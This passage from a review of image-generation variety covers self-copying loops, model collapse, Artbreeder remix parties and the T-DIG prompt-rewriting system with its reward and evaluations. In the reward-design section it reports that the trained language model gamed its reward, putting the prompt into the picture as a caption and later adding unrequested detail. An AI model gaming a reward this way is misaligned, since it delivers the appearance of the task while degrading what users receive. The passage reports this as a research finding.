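A loop can also feed each picture straight back to a model without first describing it in words. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) gave Nano Banana Pro, a Google model that edits images, its own latest picture and asked for an exact copy, 100 times in a row. Small flaws built up into visible noise, often within five to ten rounds, and fine detail disappeared, but the pictures did not turn into lighthouses or palaces. In a grid of cartoon portraits, the characters' eyes went from four colours to two.

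The researchers also had the model reduce a picture to patches of colour and outlines, then rebuild it from them. This removed the noise but preserved little of the content over several rounds. Descriptions may have a similar effect, since a sentence about a forest leaves out specks and smears, along with most of what made that forest distinctive.

Automatic checks often missed the damage. Of 23 common measures of picture quality, 21 sometimes gave noisy copies better scores than clean originals. A developer who relied on such a measure to filter training data could let damaged pictures through.

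### How loops differ from model collapse

In all these experiments, the models stayed the same and only the pictures changed. *Model collapse* happens when developers train a new model on an earlier model's output, then train another on the new model's output. Rare kinds of picture tend to disappear first.

Suppose 1% of a model's pictures show windmills, and a developer trains the next model only on 100 pictures from the first. The chance that none of the 100 shows a windmill is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the new model has no windmills to learn from, and neither does any later model trained only on its pictures. If the model in a loop is never retrained, a chain of pictures may lose its windmill, but the model can still draw one for the next person who asks.

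Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) compared the two processes directly in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*. In one, they kept a diffusion model fixed and based each new picture on features of the previous one. In the other, they trained models from scratch in each generation, using only the previous generation's pictures.

Models retrained on handwritten digits still produced recognisable numbers but repeated the same few shapes. Retraining on more varied photographs with category labels reduced most objects to textures and blobs of colour within five generations. The fixed model's pictures kept some rough features of each category, but the objects in them were tangled.

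Both processes can therefore reduce variety, but a loss from retraining affects everyone who uses the new model. The experiment by Vats and colleagues is a severe test, since developers can keep real photographs in their training data. The two processes can also combine if people publish pictures from a loop and a developer later trains a model on them.

### Remix parties on Artbreeder

Artbreeder is a website where people make new pictures by combining existing ones, with or without a text prompt. It now runs on Stable Diffusion and FLUX. Since April 2024, it has held daily "remix parties", which begin with a single picture from the site. Participants can remix any picture already in the party and are asked to "keep some aspect of the original while adding your own twist".

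A remix party branches, unlike a loop between two models. Participants choose which pictures to build on, so one picture may have ten descendants and another none. Youngblood and colleagues analysed 130,882 pictures from 368 parties held over 13 months.

To measure novelty, they computed an embedding for each picture and trained a neural network on half of the parties to estimate how crowded each region of the embedding space was. They then scored the other half, 65,108 pictures by 780 people, using

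novelty = −ln(density)

A picture scores 2.3 points higher than another if its region is one tenth as crowded. The researchers then rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1. As a check, they calculated each picture's average distance from its ten nearest neighbours, which gave similar results (a correlation of 0.85).

The novelty score measures how unusual a picture is for Artbreeder. Low-scoring pictures were polished fantasy portraits of women that looked almost the same. High-scoring pictures included mock magazine covers, cartoon interiors and poster-like landscapes, although a few of the highest-scoring were broken images.

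To measure complexity, a program divided each picture into areas of similar pixels and counted them. A plain face against a dark background would have few areas, and a crowded market would have many. The count measures visual detail, not the complexity of an idea. Its correlation with the number of everyday objects that another program found in the picture was only 0.26.

### What changed during a party

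Youngblood and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the influences on each new picture. The table shows how many standard deviations the picture's novelty or complexity changed when one influence rose by one standard deviation.

| Influence | Novelty of the new picture | Complexity of the new picture |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the pictures it came from | +0.457 | +0.052 |
| Complexity of the pictures it came from | +0.057 | +0.442 |
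| Time since the party began | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Number of participants | +0.022 | −0.045 |

The pictures that people remixed had by far the largest effects. The effect of time on novelty looks negligible, but the model adjusted for the novelty of the earlier pictures, so the estimate leaves out any decline that came from those pictures becoming more ordinary too. In the unadjusted data, novelty rose for the first six to nine hours of a party and then fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, a modest but noticeable drop.

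People also made smaller changes as the chains grew longer. The average cosine distance between a picture and the ones it came from fell from 0.45 for the first remix to 0.30 after 13 or more. Smaller changes are a common sign of convergence in iterated learning, but they show only that each chain is stabilising. The evidence that the pictures in a party became more alike is weaker. From the third remix onwards, their overall spread narrowed in 73% of parties.

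Over the course of a party, pictures drifted towards the site's usual portrait style. The researchers sorted the pictures into 15 groups and found that the share of close-up portraits of women rose by 3.3 percentage points, armoured fantasy figures by 2.6 and women in period gowns by 2.1. Landscapes and architecture fell by 5.1 points. But overall, the pictures became only slightly more concentrated in a few groups.

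Hintze's machine loops often ended in landscapes and grand interiors, the kinds of scene that became less common on Artbreeder. The models, instructions and starting pictures all differed, so the comparison doesn't explain either trend, but it does suggest that such chains don't all lead to the same motifs.

### Liked, but not remixed

A picture one standard deviation more novel than another received about 4% more likes, much as unusual subjects tended to gain favourites on the art-sharing platform. Novelty had no clear effect on how many times people remixed a picture. A picture one standard deviation more complex than another received about 7% fewer remixes, with no clear difference in likes.

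One possible reason is that simple pictures are easier to change. Youngblood and colleagues compare this to hip-hop and electronic music, where producers often sample plain drum breaks. If they are right, chains may become simpler partly because of what people choose to build on. An experiment with a single line of people can't show this effect. However, the statistical model explained only 7% of the variation in remixes, and almost two thirds of the pictures had no remixes. The researchers also couldn't tell which pictures each person had seen.

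Larger parties produced slightly more novel and slightly less complex pictures. The effect on complexity held in every check, but the effect on novelty was no longer clear among pictures made from two or more others. Pictures received about 21% fewer likes each when a party was one standard deviation larger. The researchers speculate that competition for attention encourages quick, simple remixes.

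The researchers draw no conclusion about whether combining very different pictures helps people find new ideas. The full data seemed to show that it does, but the effect reversed among pictures that had more than one source.

The study can't separate people's preferences from the biases of the image models. Participants may choose portraits because they like them or expect others to, or the models may push remixes towards portraits whatever people ask for. A test could start from the same pictures and have a program choose at random what to remix, with no text prompts. If portraits still became more common, people's choices could not be the whole explanation.

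## Letting users say what should vary

Participants in Artbreeder's remix parties could choose among pictures other people had made. Someone working alone with an image generator usually chooses among the four to eight pictures it returns for a prompt, and these may hardly differ. Methods that make them differ more don't necessarily vary what the user cares about. Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues showed people images for "people sitting at a table with laptops and books". One person wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people doing different things, and a third wanted a range of ethnicities.

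The *T-DIG* system (October 2026) lets the user name the attribute that should differ between pictures. A language model then writes a separate prompt for each picture, while the image model stays unchanged. Unlike the hidden prompt rewriting that some providers do, this lets the user choose what to vary.

### Two earlier tools

In *DesignAID*, Cai, Rick and colleagues (2023) combined a language model with an image generator to help designers out of design fixation. The tool had two modes, according to Eastwood's *A generative AI tool to inspire creative workers*. Direct Input drew pictures from the designer's own phrase, while New Idea produced related phrases with different meanings and then drew those. In the study, 87 designers recruited online made mood boards, which are collections of images that set a project's direction, for projects such as a chair for children.

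Toyota Research Institute's summary of the study, *DesignAID* (2023), reports that the designers found generated pictures more inspirational, enjoyable and useful than a Pinterest search. Making the ideas highly diverse made the generated pictures somewhat more inspirational but no more enjoyable or useful, and it made the Pinterest search worse in all respects. Designers with a clear vision preferred Direct Input, while those without one, or with less experience, preferred New Idea. These findings are only impressions, and Lin and Xie's students also liked an AI tool that didn't help them. But the findings suggest that the value of variety depends on what the designer is trying to do.

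*Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users choose what should vary, whereas DesignAID chose the new directions itself. In the paper's example, a user asks for ten pictures of a kind doctor and gets mostly old white men. The user adds the attribute "ethnicity", and a chart shows that more than 80% of the doctors are Caucasian. The user then sets each group's share with sliders. The program picks labels at random with those probabilities and adds them to the prompts. In a test with 20 people, the tool was more effective than writing prompts by hand or using two automatic methods.

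### One request, step by step

T-DIG accepts any request the user can put into words. Suppose someone types "a dog playing in a park":

1. The image model draws four pictures from different seeds. All four happen to show golden retrievers.
2. An AI model examines the prompt and the pictures and suggests some axes. The user can pick one or write another, and types "dog breeds".
3. The user chooses how many pictures to make (2, 4, 8 or 16), how strongly they should vary, and whether to draw a new set or edit the current one.
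4. The language model writes four prompts, such as "a beagle playing in a park" and "a poodle playing in a park". Its instructions are to keep everything the original prompt states, vary only the axis and add no more than 20 words.
5. The image model draws one picture from each prompt, starting from the same noise every time.
6. The user keeps the result or starts another round, perhaps with "weather" as the axis.

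Because of step 5, all the differences within the new set come from the prompts and none from the seed. If the user chooses editing instead, the language model writes an instruction for each existing picture, such as "change the dog to a beagle".

The language model is a version of Qwen3.5 with a small trained add-on. The strength setting controls how much the add-on affects the model, from 0 (the model without the add-on) to 1.

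### Four terms in the reward

Khanuja and colleagues started with about 20,000 prompts that people had written for image generators. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash to suggest axes of variation based on each prompt's default pictures, with requests from a pilot study as examples. This produced about 76,000 prompt-axis pairs.

Training uses GRPO, but it adjusts only the language model. For each pair, the language model writes eight sets of four prompts, the image model draws them all, and a program makes the higher-scoring sets more likely. Whereas the reward model that Chen and colleagues used scored each picture separately, T-DIG scores the set as a whole:

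Reward = D − 2A − 0.1L − 0.05P

- **D, variety along the axis:** a network called TPIPS computes an embedding of each picture that depends on the named axis. D is (V − 1) / (n − 1), where V is the Vendi Score of these embeddings and n is the number of pictures.
- **A, lost alignment:** an AI model estimates the probability that each picture shows what the original prompt describes. A is the average shortfall from the default pictures' score.
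- **L, excess length:** the limit is the original prompt's length plus 20 words. L is the average overrun as a share of that limit.
- **P, lost quality:** P is the average shortfall from the default pictures' score on HPSv3, a reward model.

Suppose the four dogs have a Vendi Score of 2.5, so D is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. Only one picture falls short on alignment, by 0.20, so A is 0.20 / 4 = 0.05. Only one prompt is over the 26-word limit. It has 39 words, which is 50% over, so L is 0.5 / 4 = 0.125. Only one picture falls short on predicted quality, by 2 points, so P is 2 / 4 = 0.5. The reward is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.0125 − 0.025, or about 0.36.

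To see what each term does, the researchers trained the language model several times with FLUX.2 [klein], a fast image model, adding one term at a time:

| Reward used in training | Variety along the axis | Alignment | Predicted quality | Words per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.333 | 0.865 | 12.34 | 18 |
| Variety only | 0.617 | 0.228 | 1.44 | 90 |
| Variety and alignment | 0.458 | 0.857 | 11.64 | 123 |
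| Variety, alignment and length | 0.475 | 0.845 | 11.38 | 34 |
| All four terms | 0.454 | 0.849 | 12.35 | 29 |

With variety as the only term, the pictures stopped following the prompt. The alignment term fixed that, but the prompts grew to 123 words, which some image models would cut off, and included changes the user hadn't requested. After the researchers added the length term, the language model began writing prompts that put the original prompt inside the picture as a caption. This raised the alignment score but made the pictures worse, and the quality term corrected it.

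The full reward still has loopholes. Khanuja and colleagues trained for 800 updates and found that, with longer training, the language model started adding extra people or too much detail.

### Three ways to add variety without an axis

The researchers compared T-DIG with three methods that don't use the user's request. *CADS* hides the prompt from the image model at the start and reveals it gradually. Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2023), in *CADS*, replace the prompt's embedding y with

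√γ × y + s × √(1 − γ) × n

where n is a list of random numbers, s sets the amount of noise and γ rises from 0 to 1. With the settings in the T-DIG comparison, the image model gets only noise for the first tenth of the process and the clean prompt after 40% of it. Since the early steps settle much of the layout, the dog can end up in quite different scenes. In the original tests with Stable Diffusion under strong guidance, the Vendi Score rose from 4.80 to 6.41, while precision, the share of realistic pictures, fell from 0.67 to 0.63.

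*Scaling Group Inference* draws many candidates and keeps a few good ones that differ. In the version that Parmar, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation*, describe, the program estimates from each half-finished picture what the final one will look like. It then keeps the subset with the best total of

Σ uᵢ + λ Σ bᵢⱼ

where uᵢ is how well picture i matches the prompt, bᵢⱼ is the distance between pictures i and j, and λ sets the importance of variety. If it starts with 64 candidates and halves them at each step until four remain, 20 steps take 184 runs of the network instead of 1,280. Drawing just four pictures in the ordinary way takes 80.

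Selection can help users find rare images, but only if they are in the pool of candidates. If 1% of the Ferraris a model generates are not red, a set of four has a 4% chance of including one, and a pool of 128 has a 72% chance. When Parmar and colleagues asked FLUX.1 Schnell for a Ferrari, every candidate was red, so the program could vary only the pose.

*PAG*, introduced in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), varies the words instead. It trains GPT-2, a small language model, to rewrite prompts so that the pictures look better and still match the original prompt. An earlier method only maximised reward and ended up adding similar phrases to every prompt. PAG aims to pick each rewrite with a probability proportional to its reward. If three rewrites have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, it should choose them 50%, 33% and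 17% of the time. The reward does not favour different breeds over different lighting.

### Gains and costs

The main test used 405 requests that people had made while using T-DIG, and four image models: Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 [klein] and two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5. These are the averages over the four models:

| Method | Variety along the requested axis, compared with default pictures | Change in alignment |
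|---|---|---|
| Scaling Group Inference | 1.3 times | −1% |
| PAG | 1.4 times | −14% |
| T-DIG, untrained | 1.7 times | −2% |
| CADS | 1.8 times | −6% |
| T-DIG, trained | 2.3 times | −2% |

Scaling Group Inference took between 3.3 and 21.9 times as much computation as drawing four default pictures. The increase is especially large for fast models. A four-step model normally runs its network 16 times to draw four pictures, but Scaling Group Inference needs 128 runs for the first step of its selection alone. T-DIG's 9-billion-parameter language model takes about 0.6 seconds to write four prompts, which adds 6% to 12% to the time for Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion.

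The averages hide large differences between image models. Variety roughly tripled for Qwen-Image, whose default pictures were the most alike, but increased by a factor of only about 1.7 for the two Stable Diffusion models. Alignment fell by about 5% for FLUX.2 [klein].

The comparison favours T-DIG because it is the only method in it that receives the axis. If the user asks for different breeds and CADS changes the park, the change adds little to its score. On a measure of general variety, the CADS pictures varied about as much as T-DIG's. The untrained language model is a better comparison because it also receives the axis. It achieved more than half of T-DIG's gain, so much of the benefit comes from simply passing on what the user wants.

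A stronger rival might select images that differ along a given axis. Parmar and colleagues' method can use other distance measures. For "a giant neon rose", a measure based on colour gave blue, orange and pink roses instead of four red ones. In principle, the program could use TPIPS to select along any axis, but Khanuja and colleagues tested only the general measure.

The main score, TPIPS, is also the one T-DIG was trained to raise, so any flaw in it could inflate the result. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* describes training TPIPS on about a million human judgements, in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures in a named respect, such as colour or pose. On new pictures, its choice matched a randomly chosen person's about 65% of the time, compared with 67.5% for two people and 33% by chance. But TPIPS can't fully separate one attribute from another. When the attribute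 was the number of objects, it rated two ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to a pair of something else, even though the number was the same. A language model trained on TPIPS could therefore raise its score partly by changing things the user didn't ask to change.

A test on 250 general captions, with no specific axis, partly answers this concern. The researchers measured variety with DINO, a network that was not used to train T-DIG. With Qwen-Image, T-DIG raised this score by up to 0.39 and lost at most 0.02 in alignment. CADS raised it by 0.32 to 0.37 but lost 0.08 to 0.11 in alignment. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) also suggests that CADS weakens the prompt's influence, since people in its user study thought a rival method preserved the meaning better.

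### What people saw

Human ratings are the best check on TPIPS. Raters who had not made the requests saw a prompt, an axis and two sets of four pictures, one from T-DIG at half strength and one from another method. They scored each set from 1 to 10 for how much it varied along the axis and for how well it matched the prompt. T-DIG's average variety rating was between 7.4 and 8.3, depending on the image model.

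| Compared with | Other method's average variety rating | T-DIG more varied and at least as well aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Default pictures | 2.4 to 3.9 | 57% to 83% |
| Scaling Group Inference | 3.2 to 5.1 | 43% to 76% |
| CADS | 3.9 to 5.1 | 61% to 81% |
| T-DIG, untrained | 5.6 to 6.9 | 48% to 58% |

The remaining cases in the last column include ties and split votes, so 43% doesn't mean that Scaling Group Inference won the other 57%. Each percentage is based on only about 25 requests. Even so, the gap in variety ratings between the trained and untrained versions is good evidence that training produced differences people can see, not just a higher TPIPS score. Training improved the combined result less, probably because extra variety sometimes reduced alignment.

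The 58 people who made the requests rated the variety of T-DIG's pictures at 3.95 out of 5 on average, and 89% found asking for variations more useful than accepting the default set. They had no other method to compare T-DIG with.

### GPT Image 2

The researchers can't train against every commercial generator, so they tested their already trained language models with GPT Image 2, whose pictures varied least in ACVA-Bench. Across 50 prompts, the T-DIG model trained with Qwen-Image raised variety along the axis by 0.27. That was about 40% more than the 0.19 gain from GPT-5.5, which followed the same instructions without special training. Someone with only an ordinary chatbot could therefore get most of the benefit by asking it for four prompts that differ in a named respect.

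With GPT Image 2, T-DIG's alignment score fell by 0.02 and predicted quality fell by 9%. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, variety rose by 0.20 and alignment fell by 0.05. These are all automatic scores, because the human ratings covered only the four open models.

### Where requests failed

Camera angle was the most frequent failure. One participant tried editing the pictures, generating new ones and changing the prompt, and the angle still barely changed. Rewriting prompts can't fix this if the image model doesn't respond to the words. Other sets varied too narrowly: a request for different styles of yukata, a light Japanese robe, mostly changed the colours, and a set that was meant to vary race included two Asian women.

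Strong variation could also damage what the user wanted to keep. In one set, an alien was no longer on the cloud where the prompt had placed her. Repeated editing made existing flaws worse, as also happened when Tang and colleagues had a model copy its own pictures. About half the participants complained about the strength slider, which one found either too subtle or "outrageous". Participants most often asked for a way to choose one picture and vary only that.

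Varying an axis such as ethnicity could also give users stereotyped depictions, as Khanuja and colleagues acknowledge, and the reward may encourage them. TPIPS would probably score four people in contrasting traditional dress as more different from one another than four people in ordinary clothes, even if both sets included the same ethnicities.

Users also have to know what to ask for. Someone who has never noticed that every dog picture is taken at eye level won't request another viewpoint. T-DIG's suggestions may help, and *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by analysing a model's pictures for a prompt and turning the main differences into sliders. Since the sliders come from those pictures, they probably can't reveal anything the model never produces.

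No test has shown that T-DIG makes finished creative work more varied. Its reward compares pictures only within one user's set. If a hundred people ask for dog breeds and the language model always suggests a beagle, a poodle, a husky and a corgi, they all get the same varied set. Collective diversity could even fall if the pictures they would have got without the tool differed more from person to person. To find out, researchers would have to give the same brief to people with and without the tool and compare the work they hand in.
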